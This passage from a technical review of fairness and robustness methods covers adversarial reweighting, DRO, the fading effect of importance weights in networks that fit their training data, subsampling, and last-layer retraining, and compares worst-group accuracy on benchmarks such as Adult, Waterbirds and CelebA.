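Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three datasets of personal records: Adult, which contains census data on incomes; LSAC, used to predict which law students pass the bar exam; and COMPAS. They defined groups by race and sex, but removed both features from the data and used them only to score the results, except in baselines that need them. The learner was a small network with two hidden layers. Since the adversary adds parameters, they gave the other methods larger networks. They tuned all methods except one version of DRO for overall performance, without group labels.

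The table gives the worst group's AUC, averaged over ten runs. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5. DRO is the χ² method of Hashimoto and colleagues, and the inverse-probability weights are static weights that do use group labels.

| Method | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
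| DRO, tuned as originally proposed | 0.843 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Inverse-probability weights, by group | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Inverse-probability weights, by group and class | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.678 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

ARL had the highest worst-group AUC on Adult and LSAC, higher even than weighting by true group labels. It beat ERM by 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC, though Lahoti and colleagues report gains of 2 and 1 in their text. They also report no notable difference from ERM on COMPAS, but ARL scored 1.6 points lower there, a larger difference than its gain on Adult. ARL beat DRO by a wide margin on every dataset except Adult, where DRO tuned for overall AUC came within 1.2 points.

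The gain on Adult appears to come mostly from Black women, the smallest group, whose average AUC rose from 0.875 with ERM to 0.942 with ARL. ERM's results for this group varied a good deal between runs, which probably lowered its worst-group score. For White men, ARL's worst group, the AUC rose only from 0.879 to 0.881. DRO as originally tuned also helped Black women, but it lowered the AUC for White men to 0.843.

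Part of what ARL does may be class balancing. Only 23% of the people in Adult have high incomes, and ARL gave large weights to all of them, including those the model already classified correctly. Adding the class to the inverse-probability weights had a similar effect, raising the AUC for Black women from 0.883 to 0.932. The tests did not include weights based on class alone, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

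Lahoti and colleagues suggest that ARL did not help on COMPAS because the groups in that dataset are hard to identify. A linear model that predicted race from the other data was right for 90% of the people in Adult, 94% in LSAC and 61% in COMPAS. The explanation is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because always guessing the larger group can also be accurate when one group dominates. For sex, the figures were 84% in Adult, 58% in LSAC and 78% in COMPAS. By that measure, LSAC has the least identifiable groups, yet ARL still helped on it.

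When the adversary received race, sex and the class label on COMPAS, the worst-group AUC was 0.681, compared with 0.658 for the version with no group labels. On Adult the two versions were practically equal, at 0.882 and 0.881. Group labels helped on COMPAS because the other features there were a poor substitute for them.

### Wrong labels

The COMPAS labels may also be unreliable. To test the effect of wrong labels, Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped a varying share of the class labels in Adult, trained on the result and measured the AUC for women on clean test data. They set DRO's α to 0.2, so it focused on the worst fifth of the data. ARL and DRO performed about equally well while fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong, but DRO got much worse beyond that point, probably because enough wrong labels can fill that entire fifth. ARL also declined with more noise, so tying the weights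 to features reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

A companion test varied the share of women in the training data without changing the labels. ARL had a higher AUC for women than DRO and ERM at every share. Its advantage over DRO was thus clearer when a group was merely rare than when a modest share of the labels was wrong.

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig continued the work on learned adversaries in 2021. They also proposed two rules for choosing a model without group labels, but Zhai and colleagues note that these rules did much worse than choosing with the labels.

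*Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues, 2023) keeps the loss-based weights but limits their size. It starts from the KL version of DRO, in which weights grow exponentially with the loss. If the weights in the ten-example case were proportional to exp(ℓ), the mislabelled example would have 93% of the total. Capping the raw weights at exp(1) would give it 19%, the same as the rare-group example. Capping limits the influence of outliers without discarding data, and a training step takes no more computation than in ordinary training.

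Kumar and colleagues report overall performance gains of 1.9 points on GLUE, a set of language tasks, and 1.0 point on the image dataset ImageNet, which are little evidence of how the method affects neglected groups. The method also has a different theoretical basis. If the adversary's limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset, the DRO objective is close to the average loss plus a small multiple of its standard deviation. Minimizing this objective can improve accuracy on new data from the same distribution. Protection against a real shift in the population requires a limit that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

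### Recent tests with noisy labels

*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) returns to a learned adversary. Its method, ECTR, divides the data into environments, such as different places or periods, which are either labeled or inferred from other information. The adversary shifts weight only between examples in the same environment, and a KL penalty of strength β discourages uneven weights. In a stress test with a fast-learning adversary, the weights collapsed onto very few examples in all five runs at β = 0.05 and in none at β = 10. The model's training objective also penalizes predictions that do not suit all environments equally well.

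Wang and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels and divided the corrupted examples' share of the total weight by their share of the data. On CelebA with 10% corruption, this ratio was 2.03 for CVaR and 0.99 for ECTR, so CVaR gave about 20% of its weight to wrong labels and ECTR about 10%. This is probably because ECTR's adversary scores an example from its input alone, and if the labels are flipped at random, the corrupted examples' images look no different from the others.

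Equal weights would also give a ratio of one, and accuracy was not much better than with equal weights. The table shows worst-environment accuracy for CelebA and worst-group accuracy for Adult. All four methods include the penalty for differences between environments. "Worst fraction" is a fixed rule that selects the highest losses in each environment.

| Dataset and corruption | Equal weights | Worst fraction | CVaR | ECTR |
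|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 10% | 50.3% | 44.5% | 46.2% | 51.5% |
| CelebA, 20% | 49.5% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 49.9% |
| Adult, 20% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 77.9% | 80.5% |

In two of the three cases, ECTR avoided the harm that the loss-based rules did, but it beat equal weights by at most 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. In a house-price regression task, it had the lowest worst-environment error at 20% corruption and the highest at 40%.

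Group labels do not solve the problem of wrong class labels. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped training labels in Waterbirds and found that group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 72.9% at 10% noise and 52.2% at 30%. Over the same range, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 52.9% for a method that uses a first model's losses to choose which examples to emphasize.

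Their own method, POTER, sets weights without using the loss. It compares each training example with a reference set of validation examples, chosen mainly from the small groups. It does this with optimal transport, which finds how to move the weight of one set of points onto another over the least total distance. A training example gets a high weight if adding weight to it would reduce that distance. POTER compares examples only within a class, so a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" is compared with the reference pictures of waterbirds on land. Its features are far from theirs, so it gets a low weight even though its loss may be high.

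POTER's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.9% with the original labels and 85.3% at 30% noise. When Jo and colleagues concentrated the noise in the two small groups, flipping 60% of the labels there, POTER scored 78.3%, while a method that corrects labels using similar examples scored 7.5%. The comparison with adversarial reweighting is uneven because POTER's reference set consists of validation examples with correct class and group labels, which give it direct information about what a rare but correctly labelled example looks like.

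## Why weights lose their effect in networks that fit all their training data

Weights matter when a model cannot fit all its training examples. In the earlier case with one prediction for two groups, the weights set the trade-off between the groups' losses. A large neural network can usually fit every training example, so this trade-off disappears.

Suppose every training loss is below a small number ε. Then any weighted average of the losses is also below ε, and so is the highest group loss. Losses cannot be negative, so the model is within ε of the minimum of the ERM objective, every static reweighting objective and the group DRO objective. The Waterbirds network that reached only 60.0% accuracy on its worst group fit its training data this closely, so a heavier weight on the small groups could hardly have lowered its training loss.

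A network with more parameters than training examples can fit the data in many ways, and these solutions differ on new data. Weights might still steer training towards a better solution. Whether they do depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to approach some solutions rather than others.

### The same boundary for any fixed weights

Logistic regression on separable classes is the simplest case. The model assigns the score x·θ to an input x, whose class y is +1 or −1. The margin z = y(x·θ) is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to e^(−z) for large margins.

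Once θ separates the classes, making it longer raises every margin and lowers every loss. No finite θ is therefore optimal, and θ keeps growing during training. Its direction alone determines the predictions. Let θ = Ru, where R is the length and u is the direction. The weighted loss is then approximately

Σ w_i exp(−R y_i x_i·u) = Σ exp(−R [y_i x_i·u − (log w_i)/R])

A weight thus has the same effect as changing an example's margin by (log w_i)/R, which shrinks to zero as R grows. As R grows, the examples with the smallest margins also come to dominate the sum. Training therefore approaches the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, the support vectors. Soudry and colleagues proved this for unweighted training in 2018.

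Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights leave this direction unchanged. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

Suppose the training data are one landbird at x = −1 and one waterbird at x = 1, and the score is θx + b. With the loss e^(−z) and a weight of w on the waterbird, the best b for a given θ is (log w)/2. This puts the boundary at x = −(log w)/(2θ), so the weight shifts the boundary less as θ grows.

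| θ | Boundary with equal weights | Boundary with w = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.06 |

The weight at first moves the boundary away from the waterbird, but the boundary slowly drifts back to the middle. With a constant learning rate, θ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so increasing θ from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps. Weights can therefore influence a model for a long time before the limit applies.

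### Weights of up to 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights also lose their effect in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell 5,000 small photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, using class weights from 256:1 to 1:256, and tracked the share of test images the network classified as dogs. Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data, it had no clear relation to them.

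The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. This comparison slightly overstates how much the weighted models agree, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting, and majority votes vary less than single runs.

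The weights began to lose their effect long after the networks had fitted all their training data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, the predictions of models trained with the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to stabilize. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so the weights may well still have an effect when training ends.

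Regularizing with an ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect, presumably because it stops the parameter growth that makes the effect fade. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit that growth and did not help. The weights also kept some effect in a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, but lost it when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization. They could not explain why. They also object to relying on the ℓ2 penalty because its strength would then determine how much the weights matter, and there is no known principled way to choose that strength.

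Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class so that the two classes overlapped, but the network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect. Weights evidently lose their effect when the model can separate the training sample, even if the underlying classes are not separable.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with weights of up to 128:1, 500 passes and three seeds. The differences between weightings vanished by about pass 230. An ℓ2 penalty again preserved some of the weights' effect when the classes were balanced, but it made no difference when one class was much rarer, which is when a practitioner would want weights.

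Vo also used two interlocking crescents of points that no straight line can separate. The weights affected the final boundary of logistic regression, which had to misclassify some points, but not that of a small neural network, which separated the crescents completely. A further test on covariate shift is hard to interpret because all the models scored about 50% at telling animals from vehicles, no better than guessing on a task that should be easy.

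### Theory for fixed weights

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove the result for linear models with any fixed weights between 1/M and M. After t steps, the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most of the order of

[log n + D_KL(p* ‖ w) + M] / (γ* log t)

Here n is the number of examples and γ* is the largest achievable margin. The list p* gives each example's share in the maximum-margin solution, and this share is zero except for support vectors. D_KL measures how far the weights w are from p*. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can change how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. Putting more weight on examples near the boundary brings w closer to p* and can speed up training.

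Xu and colleagues show that when the data are not linearly separable, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that handles the inseparable examples. This matches what Vo saw with the crescents.

Their result for neural networks is weaker. It covers networks without bias terms, trained with a penalty on large parameters. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the smallest margin, measured relative to the size of the parameters, approaches the same maximum for any bounded weights. But two networks with the same smallest margin can make different predictions on new images, so this doesn't prove that weights have no effect on the predictions.

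### Theory for weights that change during training

Group DRO updates its weights at every step, so results for fixed weights do not cover it. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study any procedure that gives each example i a nonnegative weight q_i at each step and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This class includes static weights, group DRO and CVaR.

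The argument is easiest to see for linear regression with squared error. Each step adds a weighted combination of the training inputs to θ. The weights change how much of each input the step adds, but θ can only move in directions built from those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that θ can reach fits all the data. For example, let the only training input be (1, 2), with an outcome of 5. Starting from (0, 0), every step moves θ along the line through (1, 2), and a larger weight only makes the steps longer. θ = (1, 2) is the only point on that line that gives 5.

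The exact conditions depend on the model and the loss. All the results in the table require linearly independent inputs or, for the wide network, linearly independent gradients at the start of training.

| Model and loss | Condition on the weights | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared error | None | Training loss reaches zero in the limit | Same solution as ERM from the same start |
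| Linear, squared error | Each settles at a positive constant | Small learning rate | Training loss reaches zero, so the result above applies |
| Very wide network, squared error | Each settles at a positive constant | Small learning rate, suitable starting parameters | Nearly the same predictions as ERM |
| Linear, logistic loss | Each stays above some positive level | Training loss reaches zero and the direction of θ converges | Maximum-margin direction |
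| Linear, logistic loss | Each settles at a positive constant | Small learning rate | Maximum-margin direction |

Group DRO does not automatically meet the conditions on the weights. Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with squared error on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The group weights settled, and ERM, static weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters. But under the logistic loss, training losses shrink so slowly that their sum over all steps can grow without limit, so an easy group could keep losing weight relative to a hard one.

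Exact CVaR cannot meet these conditions because it gives zero weight to the easier examples at every step, so at least one example must have zero weight repeatedly. The first row of the table still covers CVaR, since that row has no condition on the weights.

For wide networks, the gap between the predictions shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. Such networks behave almost like linear models because their internal features barely change during training. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer to ordinary networks, which do learn features. They also have no result for wide networks with an unpenalized logistic loss, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds.

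A small ℓ2 penalty changes the solution very little. If a wide network trained with squared error still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order √ε, plus the width term. On the six digits, the three methods still reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1 but not with a penalty of 10. For the weights to have an effect, the penalty therefore has to be strong enough to keep the model from fitting its training data almost perfectly.

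### Regularization restores the trade-off

Three years earlier, Sagawa and colleagues had shown how much this matters for group DRO. They trained models in three ways: with standard settings until the models fitted the data, with the ℓ2 penalty raised from the standard 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, and with standard settings but only a few passes through the data (early stopping). The table gives worst-group test accuracy without the adjustment for group size.

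| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

On CelebA with standard settings, ERM and group DRO got the same score, as the theory would suggest, and both fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. With a strong penalty, neither could fit all the training images, and the two methods distributed their errors differently across the groups. Worst-group training accuracy was only 40.4% for ERM, compared with 93.4% for group DRO.

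Regularization alone lowered the worst-group accuracy of ERM on both image datasets, because a model that cannot fit all its training data can keep its average loss low by making its errors in a small group. The gain in worst-group accuracy comes from combining regularization with weights that penalize those errors. Regularization also reduced overfitting in the worst group. For group DRO on CelebA, the gap between training and test accuracy in that group fell from 58.9 points to 6.7.

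Waterbirds fits this account less well. Group DRO scored 16.9 points higher than ERM there with standard settings, even though both models classified every training image correctly. The weights may still have had some effect, because perfect accuracy does not mean zero loss and training stops after a finite number of steps. Batch normalization may also have helped, but the CelebA network had it too and showed no gain.

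On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell with stronger ℓ2 penalties, but early stopping raised it by 11.3 points for group DRO. The type of regularization therefore matters as well as its strength, and the theory gives little guidance on which type to choose. Group DRO also gave up some average accuracy, reaching 91.8% on CelebA with early stopping, compared with 94.6% for ERM.

Zhai and colleagues write that regularized methods keep their worst-group accuracy but have significantly lower training accuracy. The drop can be small, since group DRO with the strong penalty on Waterbirds still classified 99.1% of the training images correctly. The theorem concerns training loss, which can stay well above zero even when nearly all predictions are correct.

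### Memorizing the small groups

A network can fit a small group without learning anything that helps with new members of that group. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem adapted from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. The core feature identifies the class with about one error in 100 billion examples. The spurious feature matches the correct class in 90% of the training examples, and it has four times the scale of the core feature, so gradient descent learns it faster.

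The noise features make memorization possible. Each example has 1,200 random numbers, so the noise in any two examples is almost unrelated. Adding a small multiple of one example's noise to a linear model's parameters changes that example's score about 35 times as much as it typically changes another's. The model can therefore correct its errors on the minority examples one at a time while barely changing its other predictions.

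ERM uses the spurious feature to fit the majority and the noise in each example to fit the minority, which gives it perfect training accuracy. A new minority example has different noise, so the fit to the training noise does not help and the spurious feature gives the wrong answer.

A model trained on data resampled to equal group sizes initially relies on the core feature and does well on all groups. As training continues, its worst-group accuracy on test data falls, so resampling works only with careful early stopping. Subsampling breaks the link between the spurious feature and the class, and a model trained on subsampled data also relies on the core feature.

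Real images have no separate noise features, but incidental details such as the exact arrangement of leaves behind a bird could serve the same purpose. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a large network needs to memorize few such details.

### Why subsampling keeps working

The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the support vectors. Changing the weights leaves all the support vectors in place as long as every weight stays positive, but discarding examples can remove some of them and move the boundary. Byrd and Lipton saw this difference in their image networks. Discarding part of one class shifted the networks' predictions towards the other class, and weights meant to undo the imbalance did not shift them back.

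Idrissi and colleagues measured how much each method relies on regularization by comparing its best worst-group accuracy with the best it could reach without early stopping and with only a weak ℓ2 penalty. Averaged over the four standard datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group resampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 9.4 for ERM, but only 1.5 for group subsampling. Under these limits, group subsampling reached 77.3%, about seven points ahead of group DRO.

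Subsampling by class, which discards data but leaves the spurious correlation in place, lost 8.5 points, so discarding data is not enough by itself. The group methods also differed in their best settings on Waterbirds. Group resampling did best with a penalty of 1 and three passes through the data, while group subsampling did best with a penalty of 0.01 and about 175 passes through its much smaller dataset.

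*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) links the benefit of discarding data to the most extreme examples in each group. A larger sample tends to contain more extreme values, and these determine a maximum-margin boundary. Suppose two classes each follow a bell curve along a line, with standard deviations of one and centres at −5 and 5. The rightmost of 3,498 examples from the left class would typically lie about 3.6 standard deviations from its centre, at −1.4. The leftmost of 56 examples from the right class would typically lie about 2.3 from its centre, at 2.7. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between them, at about 0.65, which is too close to the smaller class. Weights cannot move it, but cutting the larger class to 56 examples would move it to about zero on average.

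Discarding data still seems wasteful, since the majority examples might contain useful information. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) gives conditions under which they cannot help much. It considers a majority and a minority class and makes only weak assumptions about their distributions. For any learning method, some pair of distributions leads to an expected error that exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

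1 / (600 n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear, so collecting more of them cannot lower this bound. Halving it takes eight times as many minority examples.

The bound is only about 0.04 percentage points for 56 examples, so it is little help in predicting the error on Waterbirds. It also concerns the least favourable distributions, whereas real groups often have a lot in common. For example, pictures of landbirds on land may teach a network what a beak or a wing looks like. Subsampling cannot be expected to do best on every dataset, and group DRO clearly beats it on MultiNLI.

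### Losses that keep the weights effective

Besides regularizing, discarding data or refitting only the final classifier, a designer can change the loss so that weights keep their effect. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three adjustments in their vector-scaling (VS) loss:

ω log(1 + e^ι e^(−Δz))

Each class or group has its own ω, ι and Δ. For large margins the loss is close to ω e^ι e^(−Δz), so ω and ι only multiply it by a constant, and their effect fades like that of an ordinary weight. Δ multiplies the margin, so it keeps its effect however large the margins get. In the example with two birds, setting Δ to 1/2 for the waterbird and 1 for the landbird moves the final boundary to −1/3, which gives the waterbird twice the margin of the landbird. Kini and colleagues prove the corresponding result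 for linear models on any separable two-class data.

A small group needs a small multiplier Δ to end up with a large margin. But at the start of training, when all scores are zero, Δ acts exactly like a weight on the gradient, so a small Δ gives the group less influence than it would have in ordinary training. A suitable ι offsets this and speeds up training.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after 300 passes, averaged over ten runs.

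| Loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the standard loss) | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive terms ι | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multipliers Δ | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both (VS loss) | 76.7% | 78.9% |

The multipliers account for most of the gain, as the theory predicts. The VS loss alone scored 1.5 points higher than group DRO with the standard loss, a difference within the variation between runs. Kini and colleagues set the multipliers with one simple, untuned rule, so better settings may exist.

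Wang and colleagues keep ordinary weights but replace the exponential tail of the loss. Above a chosen margin, their loss falls roughly like 1/z^α. Multiplying this loss by w is equivalent to dividing the margin by w^(1/α), an effect that does not shrink as the margins grow. In the two-bird example with α = 1, the ratio of the two margins is the cube root of the weight, so a weight of 8 on the waterbird doubles its relative margin and the boundary again ends at −1/3.

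A similar cube appears in their theory, which covers linear models with many more features than examples. If the majority class is τ times as large as the minority, the test error can approach zero when the minority weight is about τ³, rather than the usual inverse-frequency weight of τ. With a 10:1 imbalance, the weight is about 1,000 instead of 10. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 on balanced test data if the imbalance is severe enough.

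Further experiments used neural networks that fitted all their training data. One dataset had images of cats and dogs at a ratio of 10:1, and the other was 2% of the CelebA training set, with 33 images in its smallest group. With the same weights, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate on balanced test sets than those trained with cross-entropy. With early stopping, the advantage remained statistically significant for cats and dogs but not for CelebA.

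Wang and colleagues object that the multipliers in the VS loss are not importance weights and come with little guidance on how to choose them. In their cat and dog test, the VS loss was only 58.6% accurate with the published range of settings. A wider search raised its accuracy by 10 points, to 2 points above that of their own loss. The objection also applies to their method, since they tuned both α and the power to which they raised the weights. Byrd and Lipton made a similar complaint about the ℓ2 penalty.

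Neither method has a guarantee for ordinary deep networks, and simpler methods remain hard to beat. Wang and colleagues found cross-entropy with subsampling to be a strong baseline on both datasets. On Waterbirds, the best combination Kini and colleagues tested reached 79.9%. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 86.0% with group DRO and early stopping, although the training setups were not identical.

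## Rebalancing only the last layer

In a classification network, all layers except the last turn an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. If the features describe both the bird and the background, a network that fails on waterbirds on land may only need a new last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in 2022 with deep feature reweighting (DFR).

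An experiment with plain backgrounds had suggested that rebalancing only the last layer might work. Replacing the test backgrounds with uniform grey raised an ERM network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. For a network trained without the two small groups, the same replacement raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. These networks could evidently recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight. A picture's score was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so changing the last layer's weights could plausibly separate the two contributions.

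### How DFR works

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Freeze every layer except the last. Run held-out examples through the network and record their features, which number 2,048 per image in a ResNet-50.
3. Subsample the held-out examples to get a group-balanced set.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the balanced set by logistic regression. An ℓ1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, sets many of them to exactly zero.
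5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the ten sets of weights.

In a balanced set, the background carries no information about the class, so using it does little to reduce the new layer's training loss. A designer could also weight the held-out examples rather than discard some, as Holstege and colleagues did when they optimized example weights for the last layer.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the held-out examples from the validation data, using half of it to choose the strength of the penalty and all of it for the final fit. The smallest validation group in Waterbirds has 133 images, so a balanced set of the four groups has 532. The balanced set for CelebA has 728. Building these sets requires labeling more images than they contain, because the rare examples have to be found first, but the whole CelebA validation set has only 19,867 images. Group DRO needs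 group labels for all 162,770 training images as well.

With 2,048 features and 532 examples, the new layer can fit its data perfectly. Importance weights could lose their effect in that situation, but DFR balances the groups by discarding examples, which still works. The penalty still helps, raising worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA. Averaging also helped on CelebA, where a single fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

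| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | DFR, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR came close to group DRO on three datasets and fell three points short on MultiNLI. However, DFR fits parameters to validation data that group DRO uses only for tuning.

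The last layer should be retrained on examples that are new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. A network that has already fitted a rare example may give it different features from those of a new example in the same group, and they saw this difference in plots of the Waterbirds features. When they left the minority groups out of the first stage and saved them for the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments, although the CivilComments network from the first stage had a worst-group accuracy of only 8.4%. A few rare examples may therefore help more in retraining the last layer than in training the features.

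### Are ERM features good enough?

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that ERM features are sufficient on these benchmarks. If so, group DRO must get most of its advantage from a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained with ERM and with group DRO, so that only the features differed. On Waterbirds, ERM then reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%, and results were similar on the other datasets. DFR did not improve the best group DRO runs, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

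Pretraining accounts for some of DFR's success. The image networks in the main tests were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds using ImageNet features not trained on Waterbirds, but only 53.9% without ImageNet pretraining. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about what ERM learns from skewed data. CelebA is better evidence, because DFR raised worst-group accuracy there from 39.8% to 85.0% without pretraining, while ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%.

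A successful refit also doesn't prove that a network learned a feature from its training data. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues placed an easy digit above a harder picture, which determined the class. When the two always matched in training, the network got every mismatched pair in its worst group wrong. Refitting the last layer still allowed it to classify the lower picture well in two of three versions of the task. But in one of those two, a network trained on the upper digits alone did about as well after a refit, at 92.1%, because its features happened to be useful for pictures it had never seen. When even 1% of the training pairs were mismatched, the ERM features clearly beat this baseline in all three versions.

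Yang and colleagues tested the claim on more kinds of shift. They trained the features and the classifier separately, using ordinary training, balanced sampling or inverse-size weights for each. They then averaged the results over datasets with the same main type of shift. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Main type of shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
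|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

They conclude that ERM features are good enough only for certain shifts. This is plausible, since a network trained on few examples of an attribute may not have learned the features it needs for them, and retraining the last layer can't add those features. But a gain of 1.1 points is weak support for this conclusion.

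The zero for attribute imbalance may also be due to missing group labels. Yang and colleagues report results without attribute labels unless they specify otherwise, and in that setting they balance the classes instead of the groups. This does almost nothing on MultiNLI, which they count as a case of attribute imbalance, because its classes are already nearly equal in size. Without attribute labels, their DFR scored 63.8% there, below ERM's 66.4%, while the original DFR, with group labels, gained 8.8 points over its own ERM network. On MultiNLI at least, missing group labels seem to explain the result better than poor features do.

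Other work points to limits in the last layer's features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. They fitted the classifier to features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues also found a limit when they tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. On images where the two conflicted, the original network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

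### Refitting without group labels for training

DFR needs group labels to build its balanced set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the first network's mistakes instead. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and refits the last layer on the remaining 20%. The weight of example i is proportional to

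β_y exp(−γ p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the first network gives to the correct class, β_y is one divided by the number of examples in class y, and γ sets how strongly the method favours poorly predicted examples. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.1 has about 42 times the weight of one in the same class with p = 0.95. The 20% has to be new to the network, because the network fits its own training examples almost perfectly and their probabilities would all be near one.

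At this value of γ, each of the four Waterbirds groups had between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although AFR had no background labels. The weights stay fixed during the refit. A penalty on the distance from the original last layer and early stopping keep the new layer from fitting the minority at the expense of the other examples, and probably also help the weights keep their effect. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the ratio between two examples' weights within a class is at most exp(γ), or about 81 here. An adversary that sets weights according to the loss has no such limit, but AFR would still give mislabelled examples more weight.

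| Dataset | ERM | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 56.0% | 59.8% |

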